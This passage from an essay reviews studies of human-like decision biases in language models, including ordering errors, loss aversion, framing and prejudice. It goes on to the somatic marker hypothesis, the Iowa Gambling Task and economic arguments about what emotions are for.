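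The good results on belief questions also call for caution, because the best-known puzzles appear with their solutions in many textbooks and web pages. A model may recognise the bank teller question as a psychology student would. A test on less familiar material gave a more mixed result. Bini and colleagues showed six models charts of a quantity that drifts back towards its average, and asked them to predict it. The higher the quantity's persistence, ρ, the more slowly it drifts back. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50 above the average, the best forecast for the next value is 10 above it. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.6 will forecast 30 above it. People tend to overestimate persistence in this way, and so did the smaller models.

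The larger models forecast the next value about as well as possible, but five steps ahead they overestimated persistence, as people do. Telling them the exact form of the process made their short-term forecasts worse, although the same information does not change people's forecasts. In another test, models decided how much to invest after seeing 1,000 stock price charts. People invest more in a stock when the eye-catching parts of its chart show gains. On one measure of this habit, the larger Claude model moved clearly toward human behavior, while the larger GPT and Gemini models only went from avoiding such stocks to being roughly indifferent to them.

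Yang Chen and colleagues found the same split when they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases using short business scenarios. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on questions with an objective answer but had stronger human-like biases where the answer depended on preference.

In 2023 a different group, led by Yiting Chen, tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices were consistent with one another and reached a more favourable result. The model had to divide budgets under changing prices, in decisions about risk, waiting, food and sharing money. Suppose a shopper buys three apples and one pear when she could have had one apple and three pears for less money. If she later buys one apple and three pears when the first basket is cheaper, no stable preferences can explain both purchases. GPT-3.5 Turbo made fewer inconsistent choices of this kind than people did, but its consistency fell when the researchers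 worded the choices differently. The study measured *coherence* in the sense introduced earlier, and a model could be coherent in these budget choices while still applying different rules to a $500 loss and a $500 gain.

### Errors larger than people's

Some tests have found that language models show human biases more strongly than people do. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) used a standard stock-control problem. A shop must order goods before it knows the demand, and anything left over is worthless. Each item sells for 12 francs, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300.

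If an item costs 3 francs, ordering one more gains 9 francs if it sells and loses 3 if it doesn't. That is worthwhile as long as the chance of selling it is above 25%, so the best order is 225. If an item costs 9 francs, the extra one gains 3 or loses 9, the chance has to be above 75% and the best order is 75. In general the best order q satisfies

P(demand ≤ q) = (price − cost) / price

People order amounts too close to the average demand of 150, so they order too few of the profitable goods and too many of the unprofitable ones. The models did the same over 10 repetitions of 15 rounds, with feedback after each round.

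| Who ordered | Average order at a cost of 3 (best: 225) | Average order at a cost of 9 (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

On the profitable goods, GPT-4 was slightly closer to the best order than people were. On the unprofitable ones, it ordered about 100 items too many, while people ordered 59 too many. The best order, 75 items, earns an average profit of about 112 francs. Ordering 134, as people did, earns about 43, and ordering about 175, as GPT-4 did, loses about 88.

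The models still showed the biases when Liu and colleagues gave them the formula. They also showed them when demand ran from 901 to 1,200, where no reasonable order could lose money, so fear of loss could not be the reason. The models changed their orders in response to the latest round's demand even more than people do. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was the least rational because it overthinks and that GPT-4o came close to the best orders, but in their table GPT-4o's orders are nearly as far off as GPT-4's. GPT-4o came much closer when demand followed a lopsided pattern, but the best orders for that pattern lay nearer the middle, so a model that always ordered about 150 would also have done well.

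Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that language models had stronger biases than people in moral decisions. The models favoured inaction over action more than people did, and most of them also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might advise an employee not to report a colleague, but also advise her not to keep quiet if she asked about that instead. People in the study did not show this second bias, so testing models only for known human biases could miss it.

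### Where the biases come from

A language model could pick up a bias in either stage of its training. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. If people who write about money usually give losses more weight than equal gains, a model that predicts their writing well will learn to do so too. In *fine-tuning*, the model learns from a much smaller set of examples and from human ratings. Raters could introduce a bias by giving higher marks to answers that match their own preferences.

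Bini and colleagues suggest that newer and larger models rely more on human feedback, which makes their preferences more human, while more data and computing power help them answer belief questions correctly. They did not test this conjecture. In 2025, Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping fine-tuning data between models with different pretraining. The pattern of biases depended mostly on pretraining, although fine-tuning could shift it. This is evidence against human feedback as the main source of the biases, but feedback may still produce particular ones. Cheung, Maier and Lieder suspected that fine-tuning for use as a chatbot caused the habits they found.

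In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) study how text about human behaviour might become a model's own behaviour. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that the two were worth the same. They also told some copies of each model that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and told other copies the reverse. The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units, with even odds of either currency. When the sure sum was also 10 units, so that copying people cost nothing, 37.5% of the copies took it if it was in the currency people preferred and refused it if it was in the other. When the sure sum was only 5 units, 17% still did this, even though taking the sure sum halved their payout.

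In the second experiment, people's choices gave no evidence that they preferred either currency. They chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone who valued the two equally would. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's explanations always treated the choice as a sign that people preferred Tenits.

Some experiments have tested language models for *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Psychologists measure it with a number called λ. If λ is 2, losing $3 is as bad as winning $6 is good. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models abstracts of published reviews of human loss aversion, then offered them a series of coin tosses. Each toss paid $6 for one side and cost a smaller or larger amount for the other.

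| What the model read | λ reported for people | λ of GPT-4o | λ of Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review finding strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Review finding almost none | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

After reading the abstract of the review that reported strong loss aversion, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.79, so it would refuse any toss that could lose more than about $3.35. Without a paper, its λ was 1.09, which would let it risk about $5.50. The review described loss aversion as a distortion, but reading about it made the model more loss-averse. When the model read the full paper instead of the abstract, its λ was 1.52. In a separate experiment, an invented study of 43 people influenced the models about as much as one of 10,583.

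The prompt may explain part of this, because it told the models to answer using only the information in the paper. A person given that instruction might well think she was supposed to answer like the people in it. One of the two researchers also co-wrote the review that found almost no loss aversion, so he has a side in the dispute about people. Reading a paper in a prompt also differs from learning from a billion documents in pretraining, though the outcome may be similar. Still, Bini and colleagues found the same effect after giving models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and telling them that a rational investor should avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers to three questions about risk fell by about 29 percentage points, and human-like ones rose by about 20.

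### Instructions as a cure

A shorter instruction worked slightly better. Bini and colleagues asked the models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second gain could be due to chance. Asking the models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers to preference questions by 3.9 points. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help on the three questions where the researchers tried it. The models can describe the theory, so lack of knowledge does not explain their failure to use it.

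Another approach is to show a model more of the decision. Yechiam and Tarabeih found that when GPT-4o judged all the lotteries together rather than one at a time, what it had read about people influenced its choices only where copying them cost nothing. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, instead let models read up to four cards about matters such as cost, timing and side effects before choosing. In one scenario, an outbreak threatens 600 people, and the model can save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. They measured how much less often a model took the safe option when each scenario was reworded in terms of losses.

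| Model | Gap with no cards (percentage points) | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

With no cards, all six gaps were larger than the 19 points that Chandramouli and Gernand found among students who had read at most one card, though the students always saw the gain-worded scenarios first, which makes the comparison less clear. The cards seem to have helped most of the models. But most of the information on them counted against the gamble, and that alone might have led a model to take the safe option more often under either wording. The format of the prompt also changed between no cards and two. Only GPT-4.1 had a gap clearly below 10 points at the highest limit.

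### Reasoning models and models from 2026

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, and all six models in the card experiment had to answer without first working through the problem. Developers train *reasoning models*, largely on mathematics and similar problems with checkable answers, to write out intermediate steps before answering. Bini and colleagues found a hint that this might matter, because when a model labelled its own reasoning on a preference question as analytical, its answer was 40 points more likely to be rational.

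*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares the choices of 20 models and 360 people on the same gambles with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the agent's at 0.86 or more. The correlation was below 0.5 for the same companies' conversational models and 0.14 for people. The correlation for people was low partly because the researchers picked gambles on which people were likely to choose differently from the agent.

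Changing the order of the options or switching between gains and losses had little effect on the reasoning models. Both changes had a large effect on the older, conversational models, which were more sensitive to wording than people were. The conversational models were therefore less rational than people in this respect, and not very similar to them. The highest correlation between a leading model and people was 0.42.

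Always taking the higher average payoff is a narrow idea of rationality. Someone who takes a certain $450 over an even chance of $1,000 gives up $50 on average, but may need the money for rent. Ge and colleagues' evidence on wording and order is more useful, because nobody's goals depend on which option comes first. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles. The researchers also replaced the stated odds with a list of past results, such as 15 wins of $100 in 20 tries, which is closer to what an insurer's records look like. Every model then chose less like the payoff-maximising agent and more like people, with a small change in GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and a large one in the conversational models.

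Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the difference. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained this way behaved like the payoff-maximising agent, and the ordinary version did not. Other parts of the training process seemed to matter little, which is a second reason to doubt that human feedback explains much of the difference. But a model trained to reason usually also does more calculation before it answers, so the comparison does not show whether the difference comes from what the model learned or from the extra calculation.

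More reasoning does not remove every bias, and it may create new ones. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models with increasing amounts of room to reason. All seven were still prone to anchoring in the same direction as people, but on framing they leaned the opposite way. There was weak evidence of a similar reversal for loss aversion, confirmation bias and the tendency to keep investing in a failing plan. Reversed loss aversion could simply come from caring only about the average payoff. A reversed framing effect is still a framing effect, because the wording still changes the choice, but a researcher who checked only for human-like answers would have missed it.

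Models may not show a human bias even when researchers ask them to imitate people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models as stand-ins for particular people on a set of classic tasks. DeepSeek's models showed no framing effect, and the sunk-cost effect was reversed in every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash. On Tversky and Kahneman's question about African countries in the United Nations, three of the models gave the right answer, 54, in more than 90% of cases, whatever number they had just been shown. This result reflects recall of a fact, so it is weak evidence of how an anchor would affect a question the model could not answer from memory.

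In another task, people and models repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would come up, when one was more likely than the other. All the models used the best strategy, which is to name the more likely outcome every time, but only 30% of people did. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make choices in conversation with a chatbot and then asked models to predict each person's choice. Models from the GPT-4 family reproduced the human biases more faithfully than GPT-5 did, including how a tiring conversation made some of them stronger. This result fits Sotala's concern that a machine without human biases might struggle to predict people who have them, though it covers only six choice problems.

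Researchers have also begun to test models released in 2026. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports three measures of confirmation bias in agents, which are models that act on their own through tools such as web search. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, all three were so close to zero that chance could explain them. They were 41 to 43 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 to 56 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 had an effect of 15 points on one measure and none on the others. A recent release date therefore does not show that a model is free of this bias, and a buyer would have to test the particular model.

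### Judgments about people

*Social prejudice* means treating people worse because of the group they belong to. It is distinct from cognitive bias, though the two can overlap. A lender whose estimate of what applicants can repay is swayed by how much they ask for is anchoring, which is a cognitive bias, but he isn't prejudiced if he does this to everyone equally. A lender who judges every applicant's risk perfectly but charges women more because he wants fewer of them as customers is prejudiced, but has made no mistake about probability. Some stereotypes are both, as when a lender overestimates the risk of lending to members of one religion. Improving a model's grasp of statistics should reduce errors like this last one, but it would not correct a policy like the second lender's.

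Researchers usually look for prejudice by changing one detail about a person and keeping everything else the same. A study by Yaniv Dover and Valeria Lerman, announced by Hebrew University (2026), used this method to compare more than 43,000 simulated decisions by models with those of about 1,000 people. The decisions included how much to lend a small-business owner and whether to trust a babysitter. Models and people both favoured those who seemed competent, honest and kind. People formed a general impression, whereas the models seemed to score each quality separately and add up the results.

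Meehl's supermarket checkout works the same way, and his evidence suggests that adding up separate scores is usually more accurate than forming an impression. But the models' decisions about money also depended on age, religion and sometimes gender, even when every other detail was identical. The models usually treated older people more favourably. Dover says these differences could be more systematic, and sometimes stronger, than those in human decisions, but the announcement doesn't give their size. The models also differed from each other, and in some cases a trait that helped a person with one model counted against them with another.

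Direct questions may not reveal a model's prejudice. In a 2025 study, Xuechunzi Bai, Thomas Griffiths and two colleagues gave eight models a version of a test that psychologists use on people. The models paired words, such as names from two groups, with pleasant or unpleasant words, or with science and the arts. Models that looked unprejudiced on standard tests still made stereotyped pairings about race, gender, religion and health. Instructions may work better against prejudice in decisions than they did for the pair of bets. Bini and colleagues cite a 2025 study of mortgage applications in which language models showed strong racial bias, which decreased when they were asked for unbiased decisions. One possible reason is that "ignore the applicant's race" specifies what to leave out, while "be rational" doesn't.

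Some decisions about people have no correct answer. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study led by Hadi Hosseini at Penn State in which several chatbots chose between two patients who needed the same donated kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependants, health and drinking habits, and the researchers compared the chatbots' choices with those of hundreds of people in earlier experiments. People tended to balance several of these facts, while the chatbots often focused on one, such as drinking. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people often took it, but the chatbots almost never did.

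Expected utility theory permits either choice between two equally good options, so consistently choosing the same one is not irrational. But that consistency matters when the same chooser decides many cases. Suppose 60% of people would give a kidney to the lighter drinker in a close call. If a different person decided each of 100 such cases, about 40 kidneys would go to the heavier drinker. A chatbot that always acted on the same slight preference would give the heavier drinker none.

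That consistency at least makes prejudice easier to find in a model than in a person. A bank can test a model for age bias by sending it the same loan application 1,000 times with only the applicant's age changed, whereas a loan officer would recognise the application the second time.

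## What emotion does in human decisions

Some of the human biases that language models reproduce may begin as feelings. A person may gamble to avoid a certain loss of $500 because she dreads the loss, and Arkin blames fear and anger for lapses of judgment in war. If emotion only makes decisions worse, people who feel less of it should decide better. Neurologists can partly test this, because certain kinds of brain damage blunt people's emotions but leave their intelligence intact.

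### Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. He survived with no obvious loss of intelligence, but afterwards he couldn't keep a job, took financial risks and fell out with his family. More than a century later, the neurologist Antonio Damasio studied EVR, a man with similar troubles who had lost part of the same brain region after a tumour. EVR did as well as other people, or better, on tests of memory, attention and social knowledge. But in his own life he could not plan ahead and tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners.

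Both men had damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. EVR and patients like him also had difficulty expressing emotion and experiencing feelings (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, *The somatic marker hypothesis*, 2006). Damasio suspected that this difficulty caused their bad decisions, and in the 1990s he developed the idea into the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means "of the body").

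Suppose a woman once lent money to a cousin who never paid it back. The loss made her heart race and her stomach tighten, and her brain linked those changes with the loan. When another relative asks for money, her brain partly revives the same bodily state. This revived state is the somatic marker. It marks the new loan as a bad option and draws her attention to the danger, sometimes without her noticing any feeling. She rejects the loan and reasons carefully only about the remaining options. Her body may react (Damasio's "body loop"), or her brain may only simulate the reaction, which is faster (the "as-if loop").

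On this account, the ventromedial cortex connects options with bodily states. People with damage there can still compare costs and benefits, but they have to do it for every option. When there are too many options or too little information for that, they put off the decision or pick something most people would reject at once.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa published a card game in 1994 that imitates such decisions. The player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins the player money, and some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the player what the decks contain or when the game will end.

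| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as C and D but lose money overall. In the 1994 experiment, 44 healthy people gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with damage that included the ventromedial cortex kept preferring A and B. The patient EVR played several times without improving, whereas healthy people who played again did improve.

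The researchers then measured the players' reactions through their skin, which conducts electricity better when it sweats. Patients and healthy players both reacted to wins and penalties. After a while, the healthy players also began to react before choosing a card, and more strongly before picking from a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response.

In 1997 Damasio's group periodically interrupted the game to ask players what they thought was going on. Healthy players seemed to favour the good decks, and to sweat before choosing the bad ones, while they still couldn't say which decks were which. About 30% of them never worked it out but still played normally, whereas half of the patients worked it out and still played badly. The group concluded that bodily signals guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without those signals.

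### Criticism of the evidence

The 1997 conclusion depends on how much the players knew, but the researchers had asked only broad questions, such as what players could say about the game. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, gave 20 students a more detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck, estimate how often and how much it would lose, and name the deck they would keep if they could have only one. From the first time they answered it, after 20 cards, most students knew which decks had been best so far. They were more reliable at reporting the better strategy than at following it, and nearly all who were choosing well could also give figures that justified their choices.

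Ordinary knowledge could therefore explain good play, though the experiment does not prove this. In reply, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and taken no skin measurements. They also said that their hypothesis requires only that emotion assist reasoning, whether or not the player is aware of it. Dunn and colleagues see this as a retreat from the Iowa group's earlier emphasis on unconscious signals, and think it makes the hypothesis hard to tell apart from other theories.

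Damasio's group may also have misread the skin responses. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and penalties. Players still chose the good decks more often, but now they sweated more before choosing them. This suggests the response reflects how much is at stake. Damasio and two colleagues answered that a marker can be positive as well as negative. But if sweating can mean either "good" or "bad", the brain needs another signal to tell which, and Maia and McClelland found that nobody had yet measured one.

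Another group gave 96 students a version of the game and split them into thirds by how well they played. Only the best third had larger responses before choosing bad decks. The middle third learned to play successfully without them.

A more direct test studies people whose brains get less information from their bodies. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that normally produce reactions such as sweating and a racing heart stop working. Six patients with this condition played better than healthy people, and patients with spinal injuries that blocked much of the feeling from their bodies played no worse. The Iowa group found that 20 people with damaged peripheral nerves were mildly impaired, but had published this only as conference abstracts when Dunn and colleagues wrote their review. Defenders of the hypothesis can argue that signals from the face or hormones still reached the brain, or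 that the brain relied on the as-if loop. No experimenter could block all these routes at once, so the hypothesis is very hard to disprove.

### Why the patients failed

The order of the cards offers another explanation of the patients' failure. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the original cards one by one. A player who takes the first eight cards from deck B is $800 ahead, and the ninth card wins $100 and costs $1,250. To do well, she has to abandon a deck she has learned to like.

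Patients with ventromedial damage are bad at this kind of reversal even in much simpler tasks. In one experiment, people learned to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone, and then the rules changed. Patients with ventral frontal damage could say that the rules had changed but didn't adjust their behaviour. In 2004 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in the Iowa game so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and the patients did about as well as healthy people.

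Bechara and colleagues replied that a somatic marker could be the "stop signal" that lets a healthy person give up a deck that has turned bad. A study of people with schizophrenia also suggests that the game involves more than reversal. The patients played the first 100 cards as well as healthy people, but when the experimenters later changed which decks were good, those with the most severe negative symptoms did little better than chance.

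Even if the patients struggle with reversal, the cause might not be emotional. A patient known as RMB, whose damage covered part of the same region, reacted normally to emotional pictures and still failed the game. About 20% of healthy adults also choose more from the bad decks than the good ones, and presumably most of them manage their lives well enough, so failing the game does not show that someone cannot make everyday decisions well.

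Later evidence also gives the strong version of the hypothesis little support. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies of skin responses during the game, covering 1,364 healthy people. Across 15 of them, the strength of the anticipatory response correlated with success at 0.22, accounting for about 5% of the variation in performance. Across eight, the difference in response between good and bad decks was small, equivalent to a correlation of 0.10. Simonovic and colleagues think journals probably published positive results more readily than negative ones.

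Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, used a different game with two machines. One machine won half the time throughout. The other won 70% of the time for the first 40 turns and 30% after that. Players found the better machine, and after the change they moved to the other one, though more slowly. A second experiment had two such changes. The skin response before a choice did not reliably predict whether the choice was good in either experiment. But each experiment had only 36 players, and a study of that size would detect a correlation of 0.22 between people only about a quarter of the time. Wright and Rakow say that answering the question requires very large samples.

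Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can clearly ruin a person's decisions without lowering their scores on the usual measures of intelligence. Damasio's explanation has much weaker support, especially his claim that signals from the body help guide decisions.

### When blunted emotion pays

In 2005 some of the same researchers reported a contrary result. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues gave each participant $20 and 20 chances to invest $1 on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar, and tails returned $2.50. Each dollar invested returned $1.25 on average, so someone who wanted as much money as possible should have invested every time. Doing so carried only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

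Fifteen of the participants had damage to brain areas involved in emotion, and all of them had done poorly on the Iowa game. Seven had damage elsewhere in the brain, and 19 were healthy.

| Group | Rounds invested | Invested after a loss | Invested after a win | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotional areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |
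| Healthy | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |

All three groups began by investing in most rounds. The healthy players and those with damage outside the brain's emotional areas became more cautious as the game went on, especially after a loss. Those with damage to the emotional areas invested just as often after a loss as after a win.

Luck exaggerated the difference in earnings. Each investment adds $0.25 on average, so at these rates of investment the three groups could expect to finish with about $24.19, $23.04 and $22.88. The choices of the people with emotional damage therefore gave them an expected lead of only about $1.20 to $1.30, and the rest was luck. The investment rates are better evidence of how the groups' decisions differed. A cautious person might have some reason to avoid the bet even on these terms, but no reason to avoid it more after a loss, because each toss is independent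 of the last.

A companion study found the same pattern in people dependent on drugs (abstract quoted in Bownds, 2011, *The dark side of emotion in decision making*). They too earned more than healthy players, who became reluctant to invest after either a win or a loss.

Damasio described a patient who benefited from his lack of fear. The man was driving on an icy road where other drivers panicked, braked and skidded. He remembered not to brake and steered gently across the ice. Damasio also reports that the same patient spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment, until someone chose one for him.

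### What differs between the two games

The Iowa game and the investment game reward opposite responses to a loss. In the Iowa game the player doesn't know the odds, so a $1,250 penalty is evidence about deck B, and ignoring it means ignoring the best information she has. In the investment game the experimenter announces the odds and tosses the coin in plain view, so a loss contains no information. Someone who feels losses keenly will tend to learn from them in the Iowa game and overreact to them in the investment game.

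The decks with large wins and penalties also lose money, while investing in the coin toss makes money. If tails had returned $1.50 instead of $2.50, each investment would have lost $0.25 on average, and the patients would have lost about $4.20 of their $20 if they had still invested in 84% of rounds. Their behaviour matched the best strategy because Shiv and colleagues chose a game in which taking risks was best. Loewenstein similarly told Discover magazine that the stock market pays people to take risks, but that in other situations they can lose their jobs and families by doing so.

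Shiv and colleagues emphasise the difference between known and unknown odds, but they did not know whether the brain handles the two differently. Real investors rarely know the odds as clearly as in a coin toss. A fall in a share's price may be chance or may reflect news about the company, and an investor who ignored every fall would do badly when there was news. Bechara has suggested that successful investors might be "functional psychopaths", who either control their emotions very well or feel them less intensely. In a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Shiv warned against concluding that emotions are bad overall, since people who lose them through brain damage typically lose their jobs and friends as well.

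The effect of a feeling on a decision also depends on where the feeling comes from. In the Iowa game, a player's fear of deck B comes from the deck itself, but players can also have feelings unrelated to the cards. *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* reports that disgust of this unrelated kind interfered with play. A machine without emotion would avoid that interference, but it would also lack whatever benefit a player gets from fearing the right deck.

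### What emotions might be for

Other arguments that a mind with limited time needs something like emotion do not depend on Damasio's hypothesis. Herbert Simon, who introduced bounded rationality, argued in 1967 that a creature with several goals and limited attention must be able to drop what it is doing when something more urgent comes up, and he thought emotion supplied the interruption. For example, a man absorbed in repairing his roof has to stop when he smells smoke, and fear makes him stop before he has finished thinking about the repair.

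Good interruptions will often be false alarms. Suppose that breaking off to check costs the man 5 minutes and that a fire he missed would cost him the equivalent of 10,000 minutes. He should check whenever the probability p of a fire satisfies

p × 10,000 > 5

which means whenever it is above 1 in 2,000. If a typical whiff of smoke meant a fire one time in 200, he should check every time, and he would find nothing on 199 occasions out of 200. An observer who counted only his mistakes would call him nervous. The drivers who braked on the ice had an interruption of the wrong kind, because fear both got their attention and chose their response.

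The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed in 1987 that emotions limit what people consider. There are always more facts to notice and more consequences to work out than anyone has time for, and logic doesn't determine which ones to ignore. Emotions make some of them stand out. Someone choosing among 200 flats would need nearly 17 hours to consider each for five minutes. If quick feelings let her reject 195 of them in one second each, she could consider the other five and finish in less than half an hour. She might reject the best flat for a trivial reason, such as a smell in the hall, but she would be able to make a choice. Damasio's markers work in much the same way, and Shiv and colleagues also accept that emotions normally help people discard dangerous options and endorse good ones.

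### Threats and promises

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions help people make threats and promises that others believe. Carrying out a threat usually requires some sacrifice, and when the time comes there may be nothing left to gain from it. A calculating person will then back down, and everyone who knows that the person is calculating will ignore the threat.

The *ultimatum game* shows how this works. A proposer suggests how to split $100. If the responder accepts, each gets the suggested share, and if he refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer cares only about money and knows the smallest sum m that the responder will accept. An offer of x leaves the proposer with

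100 − x if x ≥ m, and 0 if x < m

so the best offer is exactly m. If the responder is known to accept any sum and the players use whole dollars, he gets $1. If his anger reliably makes him refuse anything below $30, he gets $30. The anger is worth $29 to him, and he never has to act on it. If the proposer misjudged him and offered $1, he would refuse it and lose a dollar, which looks foolish to anyone who sees only that moment.

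Usually the proposer doesn't know whether the responder would angrily refuse a low offer. Let p be the probability that he would refuse anything below $30. An offer of $1 earns the proposer 99 × (1 − p) on average, and an offer of $30 earns $70 for certain, so the higher offer is better if p is above about 29%. Even a meek responder then gets $30, as long as the proposer can't tell him from the angry ones. If p is lower, the proposer offers everyone $1 and the angry responders get nothing. Hidden anger is therefore useless to a person surrounded by meek people, but Frank stressed that emotions show in the face and voice and are hard to fake.

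Promises work the same way. Suppose a shop owner could open a second branch, but only by trusting a manager she could not supervise. If the manager is honest, each of them gains $1,000. If he steals, he gains $1,500 and she loses $500. A manager who cares only about money will steal, so an owner who knows this won't open the branch, and both miss out on $1,000. A manager whose guilt would feel as bad as losing $600 values stealing at only $900, so he stays honest. If the owner can see this about him, she gives him the job, and his capacity for guilt leaves him $1,000 better off.

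These emotions can also leave both players with nothing, as when the proposer is too proud to give away more than $20 and the responder refuses anything below $30. A responder's anger helps only if the proposer knows about it before making the offer and is willing to offer more.

### Unfair offers from a machine

People may feel less of this anger towards machines. According to a press release from BlueSky Education, Suhas Vijayakumar, Yuna Yang and David DeFranza of University College Dublin ran an ultimatum game with real money, in which the partner proposed to keep $0.90 of a dollar and give the participant $0.10. Participants who believed the partner was an AI were significantly more likely to accept than those who believed it was a person.

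The release calls accepting the economically rational choice because ten cents is more than nothing, but this is true only if the participant's goal is money. Someone who would give up ten cents to avoid rewarding a greedy partner makes no mistake by refusing. The release does not give the size of the difference, and the researchers caution that people may be adjusting to a partner they believe is logical rather than to AI as such. Vijayakumar also speculates that people expect fairness and reciprocity from one another. If so, the same offer may not insult them when it comes from a program.

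If the pattern holds for larger sums, companies could profit from it. Suppose 40% of people would refuse $1 out of $100 from a human negotiator, only 20% would refuse it from an AI, and everyone would accept $30. The human would earn 0.6 × 99 = $59.40 on average by offering $1, so he does better to offer $30 and keep $70. The AI would earn 0.8 × 99 = $79.20 on average by offering $1, so its owner would have it do that. Customers would be calmer when dealing with the AI, but most would get $1 instead of $30.

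### Doing the same jobs without emotion

Someone who thinks unemotional machines will outperform people can reasonably reply that engineers could build a machine without emotions to do each job that emotions do in human decisions. A warehouse robot can monitor its battery and abandon a delivery when the charge gets low. A program can rank 200 flats by a rough score and study only the top five.

People can take emotions into account in a decision without feeling them at the time. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, describe an investor who imagines how disappointed she would be if she bought a share and it fell. When she chooses, the disappointment is only a prediction, and a program could make the same kind of prediction. Some researchers want to copy the brain's supposed method more closely. *Biomimetic Synthetic Somatic Markers in the Pixelverse*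 proposes giving AI systems signals modelled on Damasio's somatic markers, though it overstates how settled the evidence for those markers is. Such signals could be useful in a machine even if Damasio's hypothesis is wrong about people.

A machine might do some of these jobs better. Fear stops the man on the roof, but it also keeps the driver on the ice from thinking clearly. An engineer can design a machine's alarm separately from its response. A program could reduce its investments after a loss only to the extent that the loss was evidence of worse odds, and it would then do well in both the Iowa game and the investment game. It would have to judge whether a loss is evidence about the odds, as with the Iowa decks, or just chance, as with the coin in the investment game. That is easy in a laboratory but difficult in a stock market.

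A simple program can be written to refuse every offer below $30, and if the other side can read the code, that threat may be more credible than an angry face. But the proposer also has to know that this is the code running and that the owner won't override it once someone offers $20. A language model has no single line of code that sets its minimum. Its refusals depend on its training and on the wording of the conversation, so a patient proposer might persuade it to accept less.

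Anyone who replies in this way no longer claims that a lack of emotion is an advantage in itself. Any advantage comes from what the engineers put in place of emotion. Two negotiating programs could both be free of anger, yet the one that accepts any positive sum would get $1, while the one with a rule against low offers would get $30 if its opponent believed it would follow the rule.

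## Emotion-like states in AI systems

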